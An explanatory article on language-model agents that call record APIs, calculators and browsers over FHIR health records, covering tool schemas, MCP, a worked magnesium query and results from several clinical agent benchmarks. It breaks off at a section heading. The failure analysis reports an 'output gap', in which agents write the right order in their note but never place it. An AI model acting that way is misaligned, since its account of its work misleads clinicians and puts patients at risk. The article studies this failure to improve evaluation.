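# Language-model agents that choose among tools to work with patient records: record APIs, browsers and medical calculators

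## How a language model chooses and calls a tool

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and uses the model's output to determine which other software runs. In a hospital, the task might be to answer a question about a laboratory result, calculate a dose or order a test. The model itself has no access to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital system that stores a patient's data and orders. It produces text, and when that text is a request to run a named program with stated inputs, ordinary software runs the program and returns the result to the model.

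Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: works in steps that depend on earlier output, calls outside tools or databases, keeps a memory of the task, or coordinates several roles. A chatbot that answers a medical question in a single pass does not qualify. They reviewed 223 studies and found that most research still takes place in benchmarks and controlled tests, not in clinical practice.

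### The function library and the agent loop

An agent's function library is the set of tools it may call. Each tool has a tool schema, a machine-readable description that gives its name, its purpose, its arguments and their types. A schema for a tool that searches a patient's measurements could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "fhir_observation_search",
  "description": "Search one patient's laboratory results by code and date",
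  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "patient": { "type": "string", "description": "Patient id" },
      "code": { "type": "string", "description": "Laboratory code" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Date filter" },
      "sort": { "type": "string", "description": "Sort order" },
      "count": { "type": "integer", "description": "Results per page" }
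    },
    "required": ["patient", "code"]
  }
}
```

The description is a few sentences of plain English, and it matters as much as the types do. The model does not see the code behind the tools, so when two tools look alike, it has to choose between them mostly by their names and descriptions.

The agent loop is the cycle in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It starts when the application (the program built around the model) sends the model its general instructions, the user's request and the schemas of all available tools. The model then generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. This text may be an ordinary answer or a tool call, which gives the name of one tool and a value for each argument. The model generates the name and arguments as a likely continuation of the text so far, without looking the tool up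 in a register, so it can name a tool that does not exist or copy a patient number wrongly.

The application then handles the request with conventional computing. It inspects and validates the request, runs the matching function and returns the result to the model, according to Aalto University's course text *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the application sends back the tool definitions and the original prompt along with the call and its output. The model then writes an answer or another call. The loop ends when the model gives its answer or the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

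Developers can force the arguments a model generates to follow the tool's schema. OpenAI has offered a strict setting for this on supported models since 2024. The setting prevents a model from leaving out the patient number or giving a word where the tool needs an integer, but the model can still supply a correctly formatted number that belongs to another patient.

### Record interfaces, calculators and browsers

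These libraries contain three kinds of tools. A record API (application programming interface) lets software query or change the EHR directly. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave their agent separate tools for finding patients, searching laboratory observations, searching and filing vital signs, looking up procedures and diagnoses, and creating prescriptions and other orders. In an earlier design, the model wrote the raw web requests itself and often got the syntax wrong.

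Agents use calculators because language models make arithmetic mistakes. Chen and colleagues built one that evaluates a short Python expression, so it can average glucose readings or work out the hours between two events. A medical calculator also contains a clinical formula, such as one that estimates kidney function from age, weight and a blood test. The model must still pick the right formula and supply the right inputs, but it doesn't have to produce the equation itself.

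A browser tool opens web pages. An agent can use it to look up a drug guideline or, where no API is available, to operate a record system by clicking and typing on its screens. A record API returns labeled fields, but a browser returns a page of text or an image, so the model must identify which number is the result and which button submits the order.

### How FHIR organizes a record

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is the standard format and web interface for exchanging health records. It divides a record into typed units called resources. A Patient resource holds a person's identity, an Observation holds a measurement, a MedicationRequest holds a prescription, and a ServiceRequest holds an order, such as one for a test or a referral. Resources refer to one another. An Observation carries a reference such as `Patient/23` instead of the patient's details, so an agent that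 starts from a name has to find the Patient resource first and then request the measurements that refer to it.

A search names a resource type and adds parameters that narrow it. In Release 4 of FHIR, the standard published by the standards organization HL7, the prefix `ge` before a date means "on or after", `_sort=-date` puts the newest result first, and `_count=1` limits the page to one result. HL7 suggests combining the sort and the count to fetch only the latest match. But servers need not support every parameter, so a query that works in one hospital may not work in another.

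Filters can also exclude records that the person asking wanted to see. In HL7's example, a search for allergies with the status "active" leaves out every allergy with no recorded status. HL7 calls this "probably unsafe" because a clinician would usually want to see those allergies too. A second query for entries with no status can retrieve them.

A code identifies what was measured, and the main international system of codes for laboratory tests is LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes). LOINC has more than one code for magnesium in the blood. Find-A-Code's *Magnesium|Pt|Ser/Plas|24.305 g/mole* gives 19123-9 for magnesium by mass and 2601-3 for magnesium in moles. Laboratories also have their own codes. St. Lukes Hospital Laboratory's *Magnesium, Plasma or Serum* pairs the local code MG with 19123-9, Labcorp's *Magnesium* pairs 001537 with the same LOINC code, and the Government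 of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Magnesium* pairs MAGNE with 2601-3. A model may well have learned the LOINC codes in training, but it can't determine which local code a given hospital uses unless someone supplies it or a tool looks it up.

The most important distinction for safety is between a read call, which only fetches data, and a write call, which creates or changes something in the record. In HL7's FHIR web interface, GET fetches a resource, POST creates one, PUT replaces an existing one, PATCH changes part of it and DELETE removes it. FHIR servers also accept searches by POST, at an address ending in `_search`. These searches change nothing, so a safety rule that blocks every POST would block some harmless reads.

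Writes are also riskier to repeat than reads. Repeating a GET does no damage, but if an agent sends a POST for a potassium order, loses the connection and sends it again, the patient may end up with two orders. HL7 offers a safeguard called conditional create, in which the server adds a resource only if no match exists, but the feature has trial status in Release 4 and HL7 does not expect every server to have it. Servers reject malformed resources and can reject those that break local rules, but a well-formed prescription for the wrong patient may pass both checks.

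### What the Model Context Protocol adds

With plain function calling, the developer of each application writes the connection to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead gives models a common way to find and call tools offered by outside servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A hospital's IT department could run one MCP server in front of its record system, and any compatible application could then use the same tools. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to a release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

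The application sends two main messages. The first, `tools/list`, returns the schemas, which the application shows to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the second, `tools/call`, with the tool's name and arguments. In the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), a tool definition consisted of a name, a description and an input schema. The current version, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also allows an output schema, which the application can use to check the structure of a reply before the model reads it.

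Under the current rules, a server may vary its list of tools according to the caller's permissions, so it can hide a tool for writing prescriptions from an agent with read-only credentials. Each web request includes the tool's name in its header, which lets a hospital's gateway block a particular tool without opening the message. The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so a server can no longer use the connection to keep track of which patient the last call concerned. The model has to carry any such identifier from one call to the next. Anyone who reviews the calls can then see the identifier, but the model also has more chances to copy it wrongly.

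The MCP specification recommends that a human be able to deny any tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, but it does not require either. A hospital that wants a clinician to approve every order has to build that step into its own application.

### Early history

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published *ReAct*, in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and reads each result before its next step. In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues introduced *Toolformer*, a model trained to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text. Commercial models soon adopted the idea, with OpenAI introducing function calling in June 2023, according to the online guide *Function Calling Mechanism Explained*. *EHRAgent* (2024), by Wenqi Shi and colleagues, was one of the early agents for patient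 records. Its model answered questions about hospital data by writing code, running it and using the error messages to correct it.

### The magnesium question, step by step

MedAgentBench, a set of test tasks in a simulated record system, includes the question "What is the patient's most recent magnesium level in the last 24 hours?" This is about as simple as a request to a record agent gets. To answer it, the model needs the patient's identifier, the hospital's code for magnesium, and the current time. Suppose these are 23, MG, and 10:15 a.m. Universal Time on November 13, 2023. The model has no clock, so even the time must come from the application or a tool.

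The library of Chen and colleagues has one tool for searching vital signs and another for searching observations by code. Magnesium is a laboratory result, so the observation search is the right choice. The model writes this tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "fhir_observation_search",
  "arguments": {
    "patient": "23",
    "code": "MG",
    "date": "ge2023-11-12T10:15:00Z",
    "sort": "-date",
    "count": 1
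  }
}
```

The application checks the arguments and turns them into a web request:

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=23&code=MG
    &date=ge2023-11-12T10:15:00Z&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

The server replies with a Bundle, the FHIR container for search results. Shortened, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "searchset",
  "total": 2,
  "entry": [{
    "resource": {
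      "resourceType": "Observation",
      "status": "final",
      "code": { "coding": [{ "code": "MG" }] },
      "subject": { "reference": "Patient/23" },
      "effectiveDateTime": "2023-11-13T04:55:00Z",
      "valueQuantity": { "value": 1.9, "unit": "mg/dL" }
    }
  }]
}
```

Two results fall inside the window, and the server has returned the newer one. It dates from five hours and twenty minutes before the question, and its reference matches the patient. The model can now give the result as 1.9 mg/dL, measured at 04:55 that morning.

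Small changes to the call can cause a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error message and looks like a normal answer. If the model writes the date filter as `ge2023-11-12`, without the hour, the window starts at midnight and covers more than 34 hours. Without the minus sign in the sort, the server returns the older of the two results. If a model that writes its own web requests misspells `date`, the server will probably ignore the filter, because HL7 advises servers to disregard parameters they do not recognize. The "most recent" value could then be weeks old.

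Units can mislead in the same way. A sample record in HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) CDS IG* has a magnesium level of 0.9 mmol/L, comfortably inside its reference range of 0.7 to 1.1. A mole of magnesium weighs 24.305 grams, so the conversion to the unit that St. Lukes uses is:

0.9 mmol/L × 24.305 mg/mmol ÷ 10 dL/L ≈ 2.19 mg/dL

The range at St. Lukes is 1.5 to 2.4 mg/dL, so the patient's level is normal there too. An agent that copied the 0.9 with the wrong unit would report a marked deficiency.

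An empty reply is the hardest to interpret. HL7 advises servers to return an empty result rather than an error when a search names an unknown code or patient. If the agent searches for magnesium under the code 2601-3 in a hospital that files it only under MG, it receives a successful response with no entries, as it would if nobody had taken a sample. MCP's error flag does not help because it marks only failed calls, and this one succeeded. The server may attach a hint about the cause, but it does not have to. Before reporting that there is no result, a careful agent would check that the patient exists and that the hospital uses the code.

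If the window contains no measurement, the agent must not report an older value as the answer. The benchmark expects −1 instead, and Chen and colleagues built a `finish` tool that puts the final answer into the required format, with −1 as an example of a correct reply and an empty list as an incorrect one. Returning −1 suits automatic scoring because a magnesium level cannot be negative, but it would be a poor choice in a hospital. A clinician is better served by a sentence stating that the record has no magnesium result from the last 24 hours, perhaps with the date and value of the latest earlier result. And if another program applies a rule such as "below 1.5, order magnesium" to the agent's output, it will treat −1 as a very low level and place the order.

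## Trials in simulated hospital record systems

The magnesium question comes from a sandbox, a copy or simulation of a record system where an agent can work without affecting real patients. Researchers load the sandbox with records, give the agent a task, and compare its answers and orders with a reference solution. Every model gets the same patients and tools, so the method is good for comparing them. Researchers can also count mistakes that no hospital would knowingly allow on a ward.

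### MedAgentBench

In *MedAgentBench* (2025), Jiang, Black and colleagues built a sandbox from the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients, with 785,207 entries. Two internal medicine physicians wrote 300 tasks, which follow 10 templates. An agent might have to find a patient's number, average a day's glucose readings, record a blood pressure reading or order a referral. Tasks can include context that a hospital's IT staff would maintain, such as the current time and the local code for a test (MG for magnesium), so the model doesn't have to find it.

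In one template, the agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 milliequivalents of potassium for every 0.1 of the shortfall. With a threshold of 3.5 and a level of 3.2, the correct order is 30 milliequivalents. The agent has to find the right measurement, compare it with the threshold, calculate the dose and write a valid prescription, and an error at any step makes the order wrong.

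The library had nine functions, six for searching the record and three for adding vital signs, prescriptions and procedure orders to it. The model had at most eight rounds, and in each it could write a GET request, a POST request or a final answer.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best of the 12 models, completing 209 of the 300 tasks (69.67%). It completed 85.33% of the 150 tasks that only read the record and 54.00% of the 150 that changed it. Its success rate varied even more with the number of steps. It completed every one-step task, 81.67% of the two-step tasks, and 23.33% (21 of 90) of those with three or more steps.

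Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71.33% on tasks that changed the record and 63.33% on the longest ones, well ahead of Claude on both. Three of the 12 models scored higher on tasks that changed the record than on those that only read it. Each template has an average of 30 near-identical tasks, so one repeated error can lower a model's score by ten percentage points. The gap between reading and acting may partly reflect which few templates fell into each half.

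The scores also combine clinical and formatting mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped a request in code-block markers when the instructions prohibited extra text. Another model answered a question about HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, with the sentence "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%". This would have satisfied a doctor, but the grader marked it wrong because the task required only the number in brackets. Tool schemas and strict argument checking now prevent many malformed requests, so the 2025 scores probably understate what the same models could do in a better-built application.

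A more serious limitation is that the researchers never sent the models' orders to the simulated server. The server took about 90 seconds to start, and any order that entered the record would have forced them to restart it before the next task, so they sent only the GET requests. When a model wrote a POST request, the program checked that the text was well-formed JSON and told the model that the request had succeeded. A model that then searched for its own prescription to confirm it would have found nothing. Hand-written rules later checked the contents of each order and could detect a wrong dose, but the server could not reject an order, so the models never had to recover from a rejection.

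All 12 models date from early 2025 or before. Kameron Black, a physician who helped write the tasks, reported "a surprising amount of improvement" from newer models in follow-up studies, especially once his team accounted for the error patterns seen earlier (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, 2025). Chen and colleagues' MedAgentBench v2 is one such follow-up, but it changed the tools as well as the model.

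### PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents longer tasks and carried out the orders they placed. The 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. They span 21 specialties and need 27 tool calls on average. A language model helped draft the tasks, and 11 physicians reviewed them against the record and the specialist's original answer.

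The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create prescriptions, service requests, appointments and messages, and one saves a file. Each task runs on its own copy of the server, which the researchers discard afterwards. Orders can therefore enter the record without affecting later tests, the problem that kept Jiang and colleagues from executing orders. The agent program cuts off any search result after 10,000 characters and recommends filtering by code or date. A model that requests all of a patient's laboratory results without filtering may miss the one it needs.

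To grade the work, Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it. One task concerns a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the body makes too little cortisol. She has written to her doctor about fatigue, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. The agent must review her record, judge whether her hydrocortisone dose is adequate, propose a new one, refer her to a cardiologist and save a written plan. On the benchmark's website, Liu and colleagues list six checkpoints for this task, and three kinds of grader assess them:

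- A code grader checks the referral. It searches the server for a matching ServiceRequest and ignores any that existed before the task began.
- A hybrid grader checks the facts that the agent collected. Graders of this kind compute the correct value from the record, use a language model to find the corresponding value in the agent's text, and compare the two by a fixed rule.
- A language model judges the other four checkpoints, which cover the agent's reasoning, the new dose, the fallback plan and the final document. It follows a written rubric with three possible outcomes: pass, partial and fail.

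In this task, a model grades four of the six checkpoints. It can miss a required element of a treatment plan or accept a vague one, whereas a program that searches for an order gives the same result every time. Failing one checkpoint fails the whole task, so overly strict grading could lower a score considerably.

In the original trial of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt. It averaged 46.3% over three runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second at 31.7%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28% of the tasks in all three runs.

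These scores were soon out of date. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), published in November, repeated the test on newer models with the benchmark's own agent program and scoring rules. The table gives each developer's highest score in each study. The November column covers the ten models for which the study lists separate results.

| Developer | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
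| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.7% | Claude Fable 5.1: 62% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6.0% | Gemini 4 Argon: 59% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 18.7% | V4.1 Flash: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus: 13.7% | Qwen3.8 Max: 53% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 5.3% | Grok 4.7: 47% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 46.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 46% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6: 17.0% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 41% |

Most developers made large gains in half a year, while OpenAI's best score did not change. Each November score comes from one run of 100 tasks, so its standard error is about five percentage points. The ranking of Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 (61%) and Gemini 4 Argon is therefore unreliable, but their lead over GPT-5.5's earlier score is probably real. The November team reran any attempt that a technical fault or a provider's safety filter had interrupted. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but in a hospital a blocked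 request would be a failure.

Current models fail to complete a similar share of tasks in a related test. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks involving scans, clinical text and record databases, which the agents explored through a computer terminal instead of FHIR tools. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 50.7%. Some of the hardest tasks required finding every error the researchers had planted in a hospital database.

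### Which steps fail

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints of their 12 models into four types. On average, 50.4% concerned clinical reasoning, 18.8% the execution of an action, 18.4% documentation and 12.4% the retrieval of data. They concluded that reasoning was the main bottleneck. But the test has far more reasoning checkpoints than any other kind, so reasoning would head the list even if every checkpoint were equally hard. The checkpoint counts and failure rates in *InclusionMed* make it possible to correct for this:

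| Type of checkpoint | Number | Share of all checkpoints | Share of failures, May 2026 | Median failure rate, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 103 | 15.4% | 12.4% | 4.9% |
| Clinical reasoning | 356 | 53.1% | 50.4% | 12.8% |
| Action execution | 112 | 16.7% | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Documentation | 99 | 14.8% | 18.4% | 14.6% |

Reasoning makes up 53.1% of the checkpoints and accounted for 50.4% of the failures in May, so the models failed reasoning checkpoints slightly less often than the average checkpoint. In November, the typical model failed about one in 20 retrieval checkpoints and more than one in six action checkpoints. Newer models usually find the data but are more likely to go wrong when turning a decision into an order.

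In the November results, agents across the ten models passed 86% of the individual checkpoints but, under the all-or-nothing rule, completed only about half the tasks.

In counts of this kind, a model may fail a reasoning checkpoint only because it never fetched the relevant result. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests ten models in a way that can separate failures of retrieval from failures of reasoning. Each model works under three conditions: it answers in one turn with the evidence supplied, it gets the same evidence inside an agent loop, or it has to gather the evidence itself through 13 record tools. The difference between the two agent scores measures the effect of having to find the evidence. No model came close to a perfect score on any of the tasks.

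Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. Most failures at reasoning checkpoints came from a missing detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The researchers attribute GPT-5.5's lead to more thorough reading of the record, as it made 41.9 tool calls per task against 25.2 for Claude. Thoroughness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kimi K2.6 made 42.4 calls per task but completed only 17.0% of tasks.

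The most common action failure in the two models was what the researchers call an output gap, in which the agent lists the right order in its note but never places it. A doctor who read only the note would assume that the order had been placed. No tool reports an error when an agent fails to call it, so someone has to check the record itself to find the failure.

Claude Opus 4.6's attempt at the adrenal task contained all four types of failure, including an output gap. The patient has secondary adrenal insufficiency, a fault in the hormonal signals that control the adrenal glands. This condition leaves production of the hormone aldosterone intact. The agent retrieved her diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, including an aldosterone level of 37.0 ng/dL. It then took a raised renin level as evidence of primary insufficiency, a disease of the glands themselves, and recommended fludrocortisone,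 a drug that acts like aldosterone. She does not need this drug, which can raise blood pressure, and her record already lists hypertension. The plan called for an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never created one. The final document repeated the wrong diagnosis. The attempt passed two of the six checkpoints.

### MIRA against physicians

Neither Stanford benchmark compares agents with doctors on the same tasks. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, using an agent called MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). The study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, but MIRA runs on GPT-4o and uses o1-preview for planning, both OpenAI models from 2024.

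The researchers took 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had one of eight conditions, among them appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. A second language model played the patient and used the documented history to answer questions. MIRA started with the patient's main symptom. It could then ask questions, request an examination, order tests, prescribe drugs and schedule procedures, and it ended the case by admitting the patient with a diagnosis.

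MIRA had 11 tools, many of which sent requests in FHIR format to a simulated record server. The server returned the real patient's results from the first 24 hours. When MIRA ordered tests, the software restricted it to codes from a fixed list, such as 246 codes for laboratory tests. This prevented MIRA from inventing tests, though it could still choose unhelpful ones, and made the format errors that lowered models' scores so much in MedAgentBench nearly impossible.

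Two groups of German doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient, selecting from the same options on a screen. One group had four board-certified physicians. The other had two board-certified physicians and four residents, which is closer to the usual staffing of a German emergency department. Within each group, each case went to only one doctor.

MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for the board-certified group and 71.1% for the mixed group. It also requested 53.5% of the procedures that the real patients had undergone, while the board-certified group requested 38.3%. A language model judged whether each diagnosis matched the reference. A physician who did not know which answers came from MIRA checked 200 of these judgments and agreed with 96.5%, so errors in these judgments are unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy.

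The selection of cases is a better reason for caution, because the researchers kept only patients whose admission diagnosis matched the final one and removed cases that lacked essential data. Real emergency departments also treat patients whose illness is unclear on the first day, and many who have nothing serious. The models may also have been trained on these records, although access to MIMIC-IV requires registration. Only ten doctors took part, so the habits of a few could have shifted the result.

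The test-ordering results depend on the interface. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values in the original records, and the board-certified doctors requested 28.3%. In practice, doctors order panels that return many values at once, but the researchers left panels out to make the task harder, so the doctors had to tick each value separately. A model can easily list 40 values, but a person with dozens of cases to get through will tick fewer boxes. Some of MIRA's advantage in diagnosis may come from the additional results.

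Ferber and colleagues also looked for dangerous prescriptions. In a sample of 56 patients, a physician found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. With so few patients, the true rate of such errors could still be about 5%. Of these patients' 468 prescriptions, 11 had the wrong dose figure and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

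In a separate trial with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, a modified version of MIRA decided which patients to admit to the hospital. It admitted all 38 who needed admission and nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions are a safer error than missed ones, but they would take up hospital beds.

### What a sandbox leaves out

The patients in MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench come from the same Stanford data warehouse, and those in MIRA come from one hospital in Boston. This narrow geographic range is typical of the field. The InclusionMed Collaboration could determine the country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its five medical benchmarks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

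All three sandboxes also run on the same open-source server software, HAPI FHIR. A hospital's system has local codes, access rules and alerts, and it may not support the same searches. Jiang and colleagues warn that their environment has no security features or enterprise logging and should not be used in production as it stands. A high score on such a server shows that a model can use a FHIR interface, but a hospital would have to repeat the test on a copy of its own system.

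Privacy rules make the records less realistic. For PhysicianBench, a language model rewrote the clinical notes in a different style, and the researchers altered laboratory values and added or removed diagnoses irrelevant to the task. The agents therefore never read the notes as doctors had typed them. MIRA's simulated patient drew on a history that a doctor wrote for the discharge summary, which is tidier than what a person in pain says on arrival.

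Pass rates also don't show how serious a mistake is. In PhysicianBench, a plan that omits a follow-up date fails as completely as one that recommends a harmful drug. Some doctors would surely miss a checkpoint too, but there is no score for specialists under the same rule, so it's hard to say how far 62% falls short of good practice.

Finally, the agent has nobody to consult. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, a 2026 paper, introduces a test with doctors, patients and records. It criticizes earlier record benchmarks on related grounds, for treating access to the record as a standalone task and not testing whether a model can follow a conversation in which the doctor refers back to something or leaves out a detail. A doctor might ask "and her potassium?" without repeating the patient's name.

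If an agent can't tell which patient a doctor means, it should ask. MedAgentBench counts a question to the doctor as an invalid action. In PhysicianBench, the program treats any message without a tool call as the final answer, so a question ends the attempt. Developers who tune an agent to do well on these tests will therefore reward it for guessing.

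## Experiments that change the record tools, the memory or the training

The sandbox trials mostly gave every model the same tools and compared the models. Other researchers have kept the same model and changed its tools for searching the record, given it notes on its past mistakes or trained it further. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran five downloadable models on 107 medical tasks under five harnesses, the programs that control the agent loop. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in results, and no single harness was best for every model and task.

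### Five ways to search the same records

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared five agent designs on 2,931 questions about individual patients. The questions come from an earlier collection that hospital staff had contributed to, and the answers come from de-identified records in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that Ferber and colleagues also used. Each patient has an average of about 9,000 FHIR resources, which take up about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) when written out in full. The researchers limited every model to 32,000 tokens, so the agents had to search the records.

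The designs combine three tools. The query generator lets the model write its own FHIR search, including codes and dates. The retriever takes a patient's identifier and a resource type and returns all of that patient's resources of that type. The code interpreter runs Python on the data the retriever fetched. The model can retrieve data only once in the single-turn designs, but it can read the results and search again in the multi-turn designs.

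Lee and colleagues scored the search separately from the answer. If R is the set of resources that a question requires and F is the set that the agent fetched, then:

precision = |F ∩ R| ÷ |F|

recall = |F ∩ R| ÷ |R|

If a question requires two measurements and the agent fetches 200, including both, its recall is 1 because it missed nothing, but its precision is 0.01. Answer correctness is the share of questions with the right final answer. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 500. The table shows results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

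| Design | Answer correctness | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn, query generator | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Single turn, retriever | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Single turn, retriever and code | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Multi-turn, retriever | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Multi-turn, retriever and code | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Without code, extra turns raised recall from 0.58 to 0.71, but answer correctness fell from 0.22 to 0.20. The agent could fetch a second or third type of resource, so it had the right ones more often, but the model had to find, sort and count them by reading through hundreds or thousands of others. With the code interpreter, the model could print a sample, check how the record stored dates and codes, and write a filter that returned a few lines. Recall was slightly lower with the interpreter, but the model could use much more of what it fetched.

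About 24% of the questions have an empty answer because nothing in the record matches. Lee and colleagues kept these questions because clinicians ask them too. The multi-turn agent answered 9% of them correctly without code and 74% with it, which accounts for about half of the overall gain from code. An agent has to check every candidate to establish that nothing matches, and a short program does this more reliably than a model skimming a long list. Most of the remaining gain came from questions about Observation resources, where correctness rose from 1% to 37%. Code lowered correctness from 89% to 79% on questions about hospital visits, which the agent could already answer by reading.

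The empty questions also inflate the retrieval scores. In the breakdown by resource type, they count as perfect retrieval for every design because there was nothing to find. Without them, recall falls from 0.68 to about 0.58 for the best design and from 0.43 to about 0.25 for the query generator.

Lee and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the best design, all four models scored between 44% and 50%, whereas o4-mini's scores ranged from 20% to 50% across designs. Current models can read far more than 32,000 tokens at once, which would help the designs without code, but Lee and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. When an agent had fetched everything it needed to answer a question, it was more accurate if it had fetched less extra material. However, this is only a correlation. Questions about laboratory results come with thousands of similar records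 and may also be harder for other reasons.

Fetching whole categories of data also uses many tokens. In *FHIRPath-QA*, Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) had models write a single query in FHIRPath, the FHIR standard's query language, and let ordinary software run it on the patient's record. With o4-mini, this took an average of 1,609 tokens per question, compared with 629,829 when the model retrieved records and then read them. But before extra training, none of the models they tested got more than 42% of the answers right. Training on sample queries raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's queries from 27% to 79%.

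### Searches that come back empty

Three of the errors that Lee and colleagues describe would be hard for a clinician to notice, because each ended in an ordinary-looking answer.

The first question was how many times since a given date a patient had ostomy output, the waste that drains through a surgical opening in the abdomen. The agent treated this as a procedure. It fetched all 98 of the patient's Procedure resources, wrote code to pick out those named "Ostomy (output)", found none and answered 0. The hospital stores these measurements as Observations, and the correct answer was 68.

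In another case, the agent had to find the first time that day when a patient's respiratory rate was below 23. It wrote a well-formed search for Observations with the right date and the LOINC code for respiratory rate, 9279-1. The server returned nothing, so the agent reported that there was no such measurement. The record did contain a rate of 21 at 2 a.m., but the hospital had filed it under its own code, 220210, instead of the LOINC code. The same mismatch could occur in the magnesium example.

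The third question was how many times a patient had received a prescription for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital stay. The agent fetched the right resources, including 77 MedicationRequests. FHIR allows a prescription to name its drug either directly, in the `medicationCodeableConcept` field, or through `medicationReference`, which points to a separate Medication resource. The agent's code checked only the first field, but this hospital used the second for every prescription, so the agent answered 0 instead of 1.

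Searching by name is no safer than searching by code. When Lee and colleagues asked for the number of hemoglobin tests, an agent matched the word "hemoglobin" in the display text and counted three. The correct number was two, because one was a different test with the word in its name. In each case, the agent needed information about how this hospital files its data. It could have got some of this by looking at a sample of records before writing its filter, or by using a tool that looks up local codes and follows references automatically.

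A failed search can also produce the right answer by accident. If the patient had never had an ostomy, the agent that looked under Procedure would still have answered 0, and the grader would have marked it correct. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can detect such accidental successes. Each synthetic patient's chart had several versions, in which the records supported a claim, refuted it, did both or did neither. The agent had to label the claim accordingly and cite the records it relied on.

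Many of the claims concerned the patient's latest completed visit. In FHIR, such a visit has the status `finished`, and `completed` is not a valid visit status. In half of the attempts, the researchers added a sentence explaining this. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the sentence raised strict success (correct labels, exact citations and a complete search) from 40.7% to 51.3% over 3,600 pairs of attempts. But where the chart held no evidence either way, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

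According to the tool calls, the agent found the visit in 661 of those 900 cases without the hint and in all 900 with it. The hint turned 226 correct labels into wrong ones, and in 170 of these cases the agent had found the visit only with the hint. It seems that the agent had often reported insufficient evidence because its search had failed, and then misread the records once it could see them.

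The effect of the hint depended on the model. In a second trial, it raised the strict success of GPT-5.6 Terra from 35.9% to 80.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change. Fuller instructions worked better in a separate test based on the records of 74 real patients, in which Cuturrufo and colleagues gave the two GPT-5.6 models complete rules for interpreting the status of each record. Strict success rose from about 63% to 97% for Luna and 99% for Terra. The rules increased the number of cases with missing evidence that Luna labeled correctly from one to all 148. A hospital that writes its own tool descriptions would do well to include such rules in full and test them on charts that lack the evidence needed for an answer.

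### Software that checks the tools' replies

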